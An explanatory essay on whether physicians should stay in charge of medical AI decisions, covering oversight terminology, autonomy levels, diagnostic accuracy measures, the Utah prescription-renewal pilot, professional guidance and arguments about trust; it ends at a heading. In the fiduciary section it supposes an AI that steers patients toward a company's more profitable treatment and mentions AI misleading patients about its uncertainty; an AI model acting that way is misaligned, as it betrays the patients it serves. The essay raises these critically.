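# Keeping a physician in charge of AI decisions in medicine: what trust adds to accuracy

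## What "human in the loop" and "accuracy" mean in medicine

Medical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does part of a clinician's work, such as reading scans, estimating risks, suggesting diagnoses and proposing treatments. Hospitals and clinics mostly keep a person between the software's answer and the patient, an arrangement usually called a human in the loop. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* describes current deployments as "substantially human-supervised". Physicians, ethicists and companies now disagree about what the person in the loop is there to do because of large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text that answer questions and hold conversations. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) points out that an LLM working alone can do better on some complex tests of medical reasoning than people who can consult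 the same LLM.

Suppose a woman has taken the same blood-pressure tablet for three years and has four left. She opens an online service, where an AI system reads her prescription history and asks clinical questions. She mentions a new headache in one of her answers, and the system recommends a 90-day renewal. Who decides whether the pharmacy gets the order?

The patient is invented, but Utah and the company Doctronic have run a service like this since around the start of 2026. It covers 190 common medications and excludes painkillers, ADHD drugs and injectables, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. State and federal law do not technically allow an AI program to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived the requirements, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has signaled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press'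 *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The headache example comes from Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah who criticizes the program. He says in Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* that a clinician who hears of a headache or a rash at a renewal works out whether the drug is the cause.

With a human in the loop, a physician must approve the woman's renewal before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the AI sends the order itself while a clinician monitors its work and can intervene, for example by cancelling the order. AI is autonomous if its clinical decision takes effect without a clinician approving that case, so an on-the-loop system is autonomous even though a clinician monitors it. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) adds the term "human out of the loop" for AI that decides and acts with no human review.

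The same software can move from one arrangement to another. In Utah's design, physicians review the first 250 renewals in each class of medication, and after that the AI renews prescriptions on its own unless it escalates a case. Five months in, every recommendation was still going to a physician, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. But news reports had called the program autonomous from the start.

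Authors also use the words differently. *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence*, a systematic review, found no standard terminology in the field. *CPT Appendix S*, part of the American Medical Association's code set that US physicians use to report their services, divides "autonomous" software into three levels. At Level I, a physician must still judge whether to accept the software's recommendation, which most people would call a human in the loop. Level II software acts unless the physician stops it, and gives the physician a reasonable chance to do so beforehand. Level III software starts managing the patient and continues unless a physician intervenes.

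None of these labels describes how carefully the person checks the system's output. *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, Duke Health's summary of a commentary by Davy van de Sande and two co-authors, lists four things a reviewer needs: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical way to intervene. A physician with ten seconds for each renewal still counts as in the loop, despite having no time to assess the system's output.

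### The A0 to A4 scale

Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, propose a finer scale of five levels. They rate one task and one action within one workflow at a time, so a single product can have several levels. The examples below come from other sources, and their levels are inferred from Liu and Liu's definitions.

| Level | What the AI does | Clinical example | Must a clinician approve each case? |
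|---|---|---|---|
| A0, informational support | Supplies information | Summarizes a patient's record before a visit | The AI proposes no action |
| A1, advisory decision support | Gives advice | Warns a physician that two drugs interact | The clinician decides and acts |
| A2, human-confirmed execution | Prepares an order that is ready to run | Fills in a set of orders that waits for a signature | Yes |
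| A3, bounded delegated action | Acts within limits set beforehand | Tells a patient with diabetes how much insulin to take | No |
| A4, adaptive autonomous management | Manages care over time and adapts what it does | Would manage heart failure independently | No |

Case-by-case approval ends between A2 and A3. Up to A1, the clinician has to turn advice into an order. At A2, the order already exists and can be released with one click, so Liu and Liu require "explicit, informed, case-specific authorization" first. At A3, the order goes out without that authorization. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* places its critical transition at the same point, where advice becomes delegated execution.

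A small change of settings can move a tool from A2 to A3. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails*, an online handbook, describes inbox software that drafts replies to patients and in some configurations also sends them. The software is at A2 when a clinician approves each draft and at A3 when it sends replies itself, even if the wording is identical. The Utah service is likewise at A2 while a physician signs each of the 250 renewals and at A3 after that.

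UpDoc, an insulin program for adults with type 2 diabetes, shows what a clinician still does at A3. According to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for the product, a healthcare provider chooses the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood glucose targets and the rule for adjusting the dose. The patient then logs glucose readings, meals and symptoms on a phone, with the option of using voice or text, and the software computes the patient's instructions from the provider's settings. Nobody approves each dose, although a clinician has approved the rule that produces it. The dosing logic is deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same dose. Even software this simple can have a lot of authority, which is what the levels on this scale measure.

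The examples of A4 are still plans. In the Los Angeles Times' *AI could democratize medicine, but better regulation comes first* (2026), an emergency physician who has joined an AI company writes that the federal government is soliciting proposals for AI that would manage heart failure independently. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, describe a federal program for cardiovascular AI agents as "nascent". Whether the result would be A4 depends on how far the software may change its own course of treatment. Liu and Liu write that A1 or A2 may remain the appropriate level, and they do not treat the top of the scale as the goal.

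### Sensitivity, specificity, predictive value and calibration

Suppose 1,000 people take a test for a disease that 10 of them have. The test has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning it flags 90% of the people who are ill, and a specificity of 90%, meaning it clears 90% of the people who are healthy.

| | Ill | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 9 | 99 | 108 |
| Test negative | 1 | 891 | 892 |
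| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Someone with a positive result wants to know how likely she is to be ill. That is the positive predictive value, and here it is 9 out of 108, or 8.3%. The negative predictive value, the chance that a person with a negative result is healthy, is 891 out of 892, or 99.9%. In general,

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)],

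where prevalence is the share of the tested people who have the disease. Give the same test to 1,000 patients in a specialist clinic where 100 are ill, and it finds 90 of them and raises 90 false alarms, so half of the positives are now ill. The test has not changed at all. A predictive value from one hospital therefore tells little about another hospital with different patients.

Plain accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is an even worse guide. The test above is 90% accurate, while a program that calls everyone healthy is 99% accurate but misses every sick patient. Sensitivity alone is just as easy to inflate, since a program that flags everyone has a sensitivity of 100%. *Beyond autonomy* (2026) gives a sensitivity of 99.9% for ChestLink, a chest X-ray system, which means that it misses very few abnormal films. That figure doesn't measure how many normal films the system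 flags by mistake, which determines how much work is left for radiologists.

Many AI systems output a probability, and someone chooses the cut-off above which a result counts as positive. Lowering the cut-off detects more of the people who are ill but also produces more false positives. Calibration is how closely the probabilities match actual outcomes. Of the patients to whom a well-calibrated system gives an 8% chance of disease, about 8 in 100 have it. If the system in the example gave each of its 108 positives a 90% chance of being ill, about 97 of them should be ill, but only 9 are. Its sensitivity and specificity would be unchanged, but anyone who believed the probability would overtreat badly. Good calibration is not sufficient either, because a system that gave all 1,000 people a 1% chance would be perfectly calibrated but unable to tell who was ill.

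The Utah results look different when analyzed the same way. TechTarget reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as a lab result. The AI escalated the remaining 28% of cases to a physician, and the physicians found 69% of these escalations appropriate and 31% overcautious. Out of every 1,000 requests, physicians wanted more information on about 65 that the AI would have renewed, and agreed that about 193 others needed a physician. The AI therefore escalated about 75% of the 258 cases that needed a physician. This estimate is rough because it counts every request for more information as a case that the AI should have escalated, and it assumes that the physicians were right. The 75% is still the more useful figure for the woman with the headache, because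 she needs the AI to notice when a case is not routine.

Clinicians' agreement with an AI is a doubtful measure. Poursoltan and colleagues warn that clinicians who nearly always go along with an AI may be relying on it appropriately or too much. The physician can also be wrong. Poursoltan and colleagues cite a study in which AI and human staff extracted hospital quality measures from records. In nearly half of the discrepancies, the human had made an error and the AI was correct.

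### From a right diagnosis to a healthier patient

Many tests of LLMs use vignettes, which are written patient cases with a known diagnosis. The LLM produces a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of conditions that could explain the symptoms, and gets credit if the right one is on the list or near the top. This score resembles sensitivity. If every vignette describes someone who is ill, the score doesn't measure how often the LLM would diagnose disease in healthy people.

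An accuracy score may measure any of four things, one of which is whether the diagnosis is correct. For the woman with the headache, the diagnosis would identify the cause as the tablet, her blood pressure or something unrelated.

A management decision is the choice of tests, treatment and follow-up. Reasonable physicians might differ on whether it is appropriate to renew the prescription, change the dose or see the patient first. Researchers have no agreed standard for grading this kind of reasoning, David Liebovitz of Northwestern University says in TechTarget's *AI shows promise in clinical reasoning, but human oversight remains critical*. They often compare the AI's plan with a physician's. Doctronic made this comparison in 500 urgent care cases and found that its AI matched the physicians' treatment plans in 99.2% of them, Becker's reports. The figure does not measure how the patients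 fared.

What the patient does also matters. She may collect the tablets and take them, or she may stop after two days because she blames them for her headache. A vignette can't show which she would do because it involves no real patient.

The last measure is her health, such as her blood pressure in six months or whether she has a stroke. Better diagnosis does not guarantee better health. In a 2026 trial in Kenya, AI improved diagnoses but did not significantly reduce treatment failure, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*. Regulators do not always ask for evidence about health outcomes. The FDA cleared UpDoc as substantially equivalent to an earlier insulin program, and its decision summary lists clinical studies as "Not applicable". The company submitted software tests and studies of whether people could use the product safely.

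To measure whether an AI improves patients' health, a hospital needs to compare patients treated with it and patients treated without it, ideally assigning them at random. A hospital can also run the AI silently, logging its outputs without showing them to anyone, and compare the outputs with what happens to the patients. Poursoltan and colleagues recommend this for checking accuracy on local patients, but it cannot show whether care improves once people act on the outputs. Once they do, the AI's measured accuracy can fall even as it helps patients. If an alert leads nurses to treat a patient early and this prevents her from deteriorating, the alert is logged as a false alarm.

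### Three positions and five disputed points

A framework from the AMA and the Digital Medicine Society, described in TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress*, holds physicians ultimately responsible for decisions that fit the patient's goals and circumstances. An August 2026 essay in *JAMA* argues that in cognitive medical work, AI alone is likely to give better care than physicians, whether or not they use AI. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI act alone on some cases and support clinicians on the rest.

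The three positions part on five points:

- **Accuracy outside tests:** whether AI that does well on vignettes does as well with patients in clinics.
- **Physician review:** whether a physician who can override the AI, that is, replace its answer with another, removes more errors than she adds.
- **Clinical intuition:** whether experienced clinicians pick up signs that an algorithm misses.
- **Trust:** whether patients do better when they depend on someone whom they expect to care about their interests and to answer for letting them down, and whether that someone has to be human.
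- **Accountability:** who explains a harmful decision to the patient and bears the consequences.

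## The case for a physician who decides and answers to the patient

A physician may be worth keeping in charge even if she diagnoses less accurately than an AI. Someone has to work out with the patient which risks to take, and answer to the patient if the choice goes badly. Defenders of this view think that a person must do this, and that a physician is the right person. An AI's higher scores on vignettes would not prove them wrong. But many of them also predict that physicians with AI will give better care than AI alone, and researchers can test that prediction.

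### What the medical associations and Robert Wachter claim

*Artificial Intelligence in the Provision of Health Care* (Daneshvar, Pandita and colleagues, 2024) sets out the policy of the American College of Physicians (ACP), which represents specialists in internal medicine. Under this policy, AI should "complement and not supplant" the decisions of physicians and other clinicians. Daneshvar and colleagues prefer the term "augmented intelligence", which the American Medical Association (AMA) uses to stress that AI assists people.

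*The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine*, a framework published by the American Medical Association (AMA) and the Digital Medicine Society in August 2026, lists five "enduring responsibilities" of physicians. Two of them bear directly on who should decide. Physicians are to preserve patients' trust through human connection and to exercise clinical judgment, which includes balancing competing risks and making decisions that fit each patient's preferences and goals. The AMA does not want physicians to keep every task they do today, and it expects some of their work to pass to other clinicians, patients and technology. It does not list the tasks that must stay with a physician.

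The framework cites no studies. It came out of a May meeting whose objectives the Digital Medicine Society (2026) set in advance. These included stating physicians' "enduring, non-delegable responsibilities" and clarifying how clinical judgment, accountability and trust "remain central". The organizers therefore asked how physicians would stay central without asking whether they should. The framework is good evidence of what the profession believes, but it doesn't show that patients do better when a physician decides.

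The AMA's other statements are not all consistent. In June its House of Delegates opposed using autonomous AI in place of physician review when insurers decide what to cover, according to TechTarget's *AMA takes aim at AI prior auth*. *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026) quotes the AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, as saying in August that "as it is today, physicians have to be in the loop". Then on October 13 the AMA released guidance on agentic AI, meaning AI that carries out clinical tasks. Its central principle is that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence", and that oversight can change as the evidence does, according to Kallur, in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*. Under that principle, an AI that performed well enough could stop needing a physician's approval for each case. Physicians would then be on the loop, though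 the AMA could still hold them responsible for the arrangement as a whole.

The ACP takes a stricter position in its September 2026 ethics paper, led by the physician and ethicist Matthew DeCamp and summarized in epocrates' *ACP issues ethics guidance for AI at point of care* (2026). It wants autonomous AI to be rare and limited to simple, low-risk decisions, with a clinician available whenever the AI is acting. Renewing a stable blood-pressure prescription might qualify, but renewing one for a woman with a new headache probably would not. The ACP also treats deskilling, the loss of a clinician's own skill through regular use of AI, as an ethical problem. A physician who has lost the skill can't catch the AI's mistakes, which harms patients.

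The American College of Physicians (ACP) accepts in *New ACP paper addresses ethical use of AI in medical practice* (2026) that AI can improve the quality and efficiency of care, but it worries about the relationship between patient and physician. According to epocrates, the ACP cites a survey in which nearly 60% of Americans feared that AI would worsen their relationships with clinicians. Physicians were divided in a 2026 AMA survey of 2,051 of them, with 38% expecting AI to help the relationship and 34% expecting it to do harm, according to TechTarget's *Data privacy, AI safety assurances key to physician adoption of AI*.

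On October 1, 2026, the AMA, the ACP and four other associations, which represent family physicians, pediatricians, obstetricians and surgeons, issued a *Statement from leading physician organizations on the role of augmented intelligence* (American College of Physicians, 2026). The US health secretary had praised AI second opinions the day before. The associations objected that portraying AI as smarter than physicians diminishes physicians' expertise (Littrell, 2026, *Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed*). Having six associations sign the statement adds little weight to the argument, because all six represent people whose work and standing are at stake. Their opponents have interests too. In *JAMA essay argues that AI will be better than docs*, the oncologist Vinay Prasad, who is sympathetic to the August essay in *JAMA*, grants that its authors profit from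 AI companies and adds that this is normal for *JAMA*.

In his book *A Giant Leap*, Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, expects physicians aided by AI to provide the highest tier of care and AI alone to be the "economy class" of medicine. In the *JAMA* essay *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, Ezekiel Emanuel and his co-authors reject this view. If "highest tier" means the best health outcomes, Wachter is predicting what researchers call synergy, where a physician and an AI together do better than either alone, and trials could refute that prediction. If he means only that patients will find the care more personal, he could be right even if AI alone were just as good for their health.

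Whyte's case for keeping physicians in the loop is similarly ambiguous. He asked Owens whether anyone with chest pain would really want an LLM to treat them in the emergency room. Most people today probably would not, but their wishes may change as they get used to the technology, and a patient can prefer the less effective treatment. To show that the preference deserves weight, those who defend keeping physicians in the loop need to explain what a patient gets from a physician besides correct answers.

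### Trust, trustworthiness and fiduciary duty

Much of that account goes back to the philosopher Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), which describes trust as accepting vulnerability to another person's ill will, or lack of good will, without expecting it. Reliance needs no good will. Baier's example is Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbors could use him as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them. A physician who chooses a drug because the manufacturer is paying her does betray her patient, even if the drug works.

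Baier also pointed out that trust involves discretion. A patient can't list in advance everything a physician should look out for, so he leaves much of it to her judgment. She can then follow up on a headache he mentions in passing, but she can also neglect him without his noticing. Her attitude toward him therefore matters as well as her skill.

Baier proposed that a relationship of trust is morally sound only if it could survive each side learning what the other is counting on. Suppose a patient takes his tablets because he believes his physician thought about the prescription, when she actually approved the AI's order in two seconds, along with 40 others. This arrangement keeps a human in the loop and makes the patient feel cared for, but it fails Baier's test because his trust would not survive learning how the order was approved. The ACP's advice to tell patients when AI is used in their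 care is a partial remedy, since patients would also need to know how much thinking the physician does.

Onora O'Neill, another philosopher, argued in her 2002 Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, that people should trust the trustworthy and distrust the rest, so it makes little sense to aim for more trust in general. In *Linking Trust to Trustworthiness* (2018), she describes trustworthiness in terms of honesty, competence and reliability, and asks what evidence people have of each. Her argument challenges associations that want to "preserve trust". If patients trust a kind physician who often misses cancers, their trust is misplaced, and preserving it doesn't help them. A patient who refuses to use an accurate AI may be making the opposite mistake. But O'Neill's argument also counts against treating accuracy as sufficient, since an accurate system can still mislead patients about its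 uncertainty or about who profits from its advice.

The physician's fiduciary duty is meant to make it reasonable for patients to trust her. A fiduciary has power over another person's affairs and must use it for that person's benefit, as a trustee does with a child's inheritance. In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), John Moore's physician had treated his leukemia and, without telling him, developed a commercially valuable cell line from his tissue. California's Supreme Court held that a physician must disclose research and financial interests that may affect her medical judgment. But Marc Rodwin points out in *Strains in the Fiduciary Metaphor* (1995) that US courts treat physicians as fiduciaries only for some purposes. The professional ideal goes further than the courts do. The ACP's paper, as quoted by epocrates, describes a duty of service that "puts patient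 care above self-interest".

Loyalty to the patient matters most when accuracy tests are least useful, such as when two treatments are both reasonable. Suppose a company earns more from one of them, and its AI always recommends that one. The AI would get a perfect score on a test that accepts either treatment, even though the company would be steering thousands of patients for its own benefit. A physician who steered patients for her own profit would be breaching her duty to them.

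Physicians do face such temptations, since many earn more when they provide more care. A fiduciary also doesn't have to be an individual, since banks act as trustees. A legislature could place a similar duty on the company that runs a medical AI and let regulators inspect the AI's recommendations for bias toward the company's profits. Fiduciary duty is therefore a good reason to want someone loyal behind each decision, but a weaker reason to want a physician to make it.

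### Whether a patient can trust an AI, or only rely on it

Joshua Hatherley applied the distinction between trust and reliance to medical AI in *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2020). He takes trust to be directed at someone's motives, such as good will toward the person who trusts, and argues that an AI has no such motives. Patients can therefore rely on it, as they rely on a thermometer, but they can't trust it, and it can't be trustworthy. DeCamp and Jon Tilburt had already reached the same conclusion in a short comment, *Why we cannot trust artificial intelligence in medicine* (2019).

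Hatherley next argues that if an AI becomes more accurate than physicians, they will have good reason to defer to it. A patient who thinks he is trusting his physician's judgment will then be relying on AI output that she passes on. Hatherley concludes that medical relationships could end up with a deficit of trust. This counts against a common defense of the human in the loop, because a physician who always accepts the AI's answer may be warm and well-meaning, but the patient is no longer trusting her to decide anything.

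One reply is that reliance is enough. Alex John London defends something close to this in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), although he is writing about explanations rather than trust. Critics had objected that nobody can explain how some AI systems reach their answers. London replies that physicians have long prescribed drugs without knowing how they work. They used aspirin for decades before anyone understood its mechanism, and lithium's effect on mood is still not fully explained. Physicians were justified in using these drugs because evidence showed that they helped. By the same reasoning, a patient has good grounds to rely on an AI if careful tests have shown that it works for patients like him, whether or not it has any good will.

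The comparison with drugs is strong as far as accuracy goes. Lithium doesn't have to care about patients to help them. But a physician prescribes the lithium, decides when the side effects outweigh the benefit, and stops it. An autonomous AI would take over those decisions, and London's examples do not show that evidence of average benefit is enough for them. The patient also can't check the tests himself, so he depends on the honesty of the researchers who ran them and the regulator who reviewed them.

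In *Trust in medical artificial intelligence* (2022), Philip Nickel describes trust in medical AI as giving it discretionary authority over a medical question. On his account, the people who build an AI and invite clinicians to depend on it take on commitments by doing so. Trusting the AI can then be understood as trusting those people, who exercise their authority through the software. Nickel does not claim that reliance is all a patient needs. His account suggests that trust would move from the physician to the developers, and leaves open whether that trust would be deserved.

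Hatherley is right that an AI without motives cannot betray anyone, but if it misleads a patient, its makers may have betrayed him. Patients may also lose something if the people they trust are strangers at a company. Even an honest and competent developer may not know that a particular patient exists, whereas a physician can sit down with the patient after a bad result, explain what she was thinking, and apologize.

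Even so, the person in the room need not be a physician. Prasad guesses that oncologists spend 5% of their week on long conversations about the end of life. He argues that a palliative care doctor, a nurse or a medical student could have many of these conversations, and he imagines a defender of AI preferring an AI plus a local nurse with an excellent bedside manner. In that arrangement, the nurse comforts the patient and the AI makes the decisions. If patients need only comfort, he is probably right that a nurse could provide it. Defenders of the physician's role need to show that the person who answers to the patient must also be the one who decides.

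### Parsons and Rodman on owning the decision

Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard try to show this in an October 2026 commentary in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*. They accept that AI can match or exceed physicians at some tasks, including diagnosis from written cases and health records, according to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026). Their argument concerns management decisions and has three premises:

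1. A management decision has no single correct answer.
2. Someone must own the risk of the decision and answer for what follows.
3. That ownership is real only if the clinician still reasons about the decision and has a stake in its outcome.

They conclude that the clinician's lasting role is accountability, which AI cannot take over however accurate it becomes.

Parsons illustrates the first premise in an essay that NDTV republished as *Dr. ChatGPT Is Getting Remarkably Good At Diagnosing Health Problems*. Marcus and Tomás are both 68 and have a slow-growing cancer confined to the prostate. Each can have surgery or radiation now, with a risk of incontinence and sexual problems, or put off treatment and monitor the cancer with regular tests. In a study that followed more than 82,000 men for 15 years, fewer than 3 in 100 died of their prostate cancer whichever they chose, although the cancer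 was about twice as likely to spread in men who chose monitoring. Marcus is otherwise healthy and can't bear to leave a cancer untreated, so he chooses treatment. Tomás has advanced heart failure, which is more dangerous to him than the tumor, and he once saw radiation leave a friend diminished. He is relieved when his physician recommends monitoring.

The example is persuasive, but it does not show that all answers are equally good. *Study suggests physician's medical decisions benefit from chatbot* (Armitage, 2025) describes a Stanford study of difficult clinical decisions in which a chatbot outperformed doctors who had only the internet and medical references. Doctors who used the chatbot did about as well as the chatbot alone. The researchers could not have scored the decisions unless some were better than others. A more modest and plausible premise is that many patients have several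 reasonable options and many bad ones. An AI may be excellent at ruling out the bad ones, but a scoring sheet written without reference to Marcus can't show whether the AI would then pick the option that suits him.

Parsons and Rodman give a second reason for the premise. Trials and guidelines mostly reflect the kinds of people who took part in the research, while patients in practice often have several diseases at once or different goals. Better AI could weaken this reason. A system trained on many men with both heart failure and prostate cancer might predict Tomás's future better than his physician does, though more data would not settle how much he should mind incontinence.

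Accuracy could not refute the second premise, that someone must answer to the patient. Suppose an AI harms only one patient in 100,000. That patient may still want to know why it happened and who is responsible. Greater accuracy reduces the number of patients who are owed an explanation, but not what each of them is owed. A critic would need a moral argument to reject the premise, such as that compensation is enough. The United States pays people for certain vaccine injuries without finding anyone at fault, and few people think a nurse must be personally responsible for the risk of each injection. This example shows that the premise is less obvious than it sounds.

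The premise also refers only to "someone". A hospital or a company could investigate an error, explain it to the patient and compensate her. Parsons and Rodman need the third premise to conclude that this someone must be a clinician, and that premise is the most open to objection of the three.

The third premise has two parts, reasoning and a stake. On the stake, they write that a clinician who will have to answer for the result weighs options differently from "a system with nothing to lose", and that one who expects to see the patient again also considers how to preserve the relationship if things go badly. This is likely true, but having a stake doesn't always improve decisions. A physician who fears a lawsuit may order a scan that the patient doesn't need. A company that runs an AI also has plenty to lose, even if the software does not.

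A physician with ten seconds to approve each renewal does not own those decisions in Parsons and Rodman's sense, even if she signs every one, because she has no time to reason about them. Their argument therefore supports keeping a physician in charge only if she has time to think, a condition hospitals may not welcome. It does not justify requiring her signature just to have someone to blame.

A physician who really reasons will sometimes disagree with the AI. If the AI is right more often than she is when they disagree, her ownership of the decisions makes them worse, and patients' health suffers. If she always defers to the AI, she avoids this harm but no longer owns much of the decision. Parsons and Rodman can avoid this problem by dividing the work, so that the AI settles the diagnosis and the physician reasons about what to do with it. That works as long as she contributes knowledge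 of what the patient wants that the AI lacks.

### The treatment threshold

A formula from 1975 shows exactly where the patient's wishes enter. Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, in *Therapeutic Decision Making*, asked how likely a disease has to be before a physician should treat it without waiting for certainty. Let p be the probability that the patient has the disease. Let B be the benefit of treating someone who has it, and H the harm of treating someone who does not. Treatment gives an expected benefit of p × B and an expected harm of (1 − p) × H. The physician should treat when the benefit is larger:

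p × B > (1 − p) × H, which is the same as p > H ÷ (H + B).

The right-hand side is the treatment threshold. If a treatment is nearly harmless, H is small and the threshold is low, so it makes sense to treat on a mere suspicion. If the treatment is dangerous, the physician should wait until she is more certain.

Suppose an AI correctly gives two patients, Ana and Ben, each a 20% chance of having the same disease. A drug always cures the disease but leaves everyone who takes it with a slight hand tremor. Both patients value the cure at 10 points. Ana would hardly mind the tremor and counts it as a loss of 1 point, while Ben plays the violin and counts it as a loss of 3. Because the tremor affects the sick and the healthy alike, it raises H and lowers B. Ana has H = 1 and B = 9, and Ben has H = 3 and B = 7.

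| | H | B | Threshold | Chance of disease 5% | Chance of disease 20% | Chance of disease 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 9 | 10% | Don't treat | Treat | Treat |
| Ben | 3 | 7 | 30% | Don't treat | Don't treat | Treat |

At 20%, treatment is worth 0.2 × 9 − 0.8 × 1 = 1 point to Ana and 0.2 × 7 − 0.8 × 3 = −1 point to Ben. Ana should take the drug and Ben should not, although their medical facts are identical. An AI that applied one rule to both would be wrong about one of them, even if its probabilities were perfectly calibrated.

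This example puts numbers on Parsons and Rodman's first premise and shows how far accuracy can reduce disagreement. If a better test moved the probability down to 5% or up to 60%, Ana and Ben would agree about what to do. Their values lead them to different decisions only when the probability is between 10% and 30%. Perfect diagnosis would remove this disagreement, but not all others. A violinist who counted the tremor as a loss of 12 would refuse the drug even if he certainly had the disease. Marcus and Tomás also disagree after their diagnosis is settled. Better predictions could reduce their uncertainty about what the tumor will do, but part of their disagreement comes from differences in what each man can live with.

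The formula requires H and B, but it works the same no matter who finds them out. Ben could tell a physician, a nurse or a computer program that he plays the violin. The example therefore shows that a good decision depends on the patient's values, but not that a human has to elicit them.

Rosalind McDougall made the constructive version of this point in *Computer knows best? The need for value-flexibility in medical AI* (2019). She was concerned about systems such as IBM's Watson for Oncology, which ranked cancer treatments for physicians. A ranking contains a value judgment, for example that a longer life matters more than a comfortable one. If designers fix that judgment and hide it, patients face a new kind of paternalism, from a computer rather than a doctor. McDougall's solution was to make AI "value-flexible", so that patients' own goals shape the ranking. She still wanted clinicians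 and patients to decide together, with the system's help. But if an AI can ask Ben what he cares about and adjust its advice, the physician is no longer the only one who can fit treatment to his values, which was supposed to be one reason she was necessary.

Defenders of the physician can answer that patients don't always have settled values to report. Many do not know how much they would mind incontinence until they talk it through, and the way someone asks can change the answer. Barbara McNeil, Pauker and two colleagues showed the effect of wording in *On the Elicitation of Preferences for Alternative Therapies* (1982). They asked people to imagine having lung cancer and to choose between radiation and surgery, which offered better long-term survival but carried a risk of dying during treatment. When they gave the figures as chances of survival, 18% chose radiation, compared with 44% when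 they gave the same figures as chances of dying. An AI that asked one badly worded question could record a preference that the patient doesn't have.

But the wording swayed the physicians in McNeil's study too. Physicians also misjudge what their patients want. *Stop the silent misdiagnosis* (Albert Mulley, Chris Trimble and Glyn Elwyn, 2012) cites research in which doctors believed that 71% of women with breast cancer rated keeping the breast as a top priority, when only 7% of the patients did.

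Tomás's physician avoids this mistake because she has known him for years and he has told her about his friend. Many patients have no such physician and spend 15 minutes with whoever is on duty. An AI with a long memory and unlimited time might learn more about them than that stranger would, if they were willing to confide in it.

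## The case for AI that decides alone, for all cognitive tasks or for some

To advise Tomás well, his physician has to predict how his cancer and heart failure will progress. Researchers have compared experts with simple formulas at this kind of prediction for almost a century, and the formulas have usually done at least as well. That record is the oldest argument for letting a machine make medical decisions alone. Some people now apply it to all cognitive work in medicine, meaning gathering information and reasoning about it, as opposed to manual work such as surgery. Others apply it only to certain tasks or patients.

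### Formulas against experts

In 1928, the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 parolees from three Illinois prisons. He took 21 facts about each person, such as the type of crime and the number of earlier offenses, and counted how many were good signs. Three prison psychiatrists also predicted who would do well on parole. The psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting success but much worse at predicting failure, and they gave no prediction for many of the parolees. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) say they know of no earlier comparison between a formula and expert judgment.

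Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, collected about 20 such comparisons in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. In all of them, the formula did at least as well as the experts. (Meehl credited one study to the clinicians, but its statistics were faulty and it was really a tie.) His colleague William Grove later led an analysis of 136 studies that predicted people's health or behavior. Grove and Meehl counted a win only if the gap was at least as large as the gap between 50% and 60% correct. By that standard, formulas won in 64 studies, clinicians won in 8, and the other 64 were ties. The full report by Grove, Zald and colleagues, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), put the average advantage of formulas at about 10%.

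In most of the 136 studies, the clinicians had all the information the formula used, and more. Their training and experience made little difference to how well they did compared with the formula. Grove and Meehl hoped to find a field in which clinicians reliably outperformed the formula, but the eight studies in which clinicians did better had nothing obvious in common. They attributed these eight results to chance and to the clinicians' extra information.

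The advantage is harder to find in medical diagnosis. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) collected 46 comparisons between clinicians and diagnostic rules, covering 13 conditions. In 36 of them, the rules and the clinicians missed a similar share of diagnoses. In two, the rules missed fewer but raised more false alarms. Grove and Meehl count a tie in the formula's favor because a formula usually costs less. That is fair if only the prediction matters, but a tie is a reason to keep the physician if the patient also gets someone who is accountable to him.

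Clinicians often reply to Meehl that they use both methods. Grove and Meehl answer that nobody can use both when the two disagree. If an equation predicts that an applicant will do well at dental school and the admissions committee predicts that he will do badly, the school still has to admit him or reject him. A physician overseeing an AI must likewise choose between her own judgment and the AI's whenever they disagree.

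Experts can still contribute a great deal to a formula. Grove and Meehl describe a 1941 study by Wittman that used a 30-item scale to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. The scale correctly predicted the outcome for 90% of the patients who went into remission, while the psychiatric staff did so for 52%. But many of the 30 items were themselves everyday psychiatric judgments. The psychiatrists noticed useful things but combined them badly. Formulas of that era depended on people to interview and observe the patient. An LLM can do the interview itself, but Meehl's evidence doesn't show how well it would do so.

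### The *JAMA* essay of August 2026

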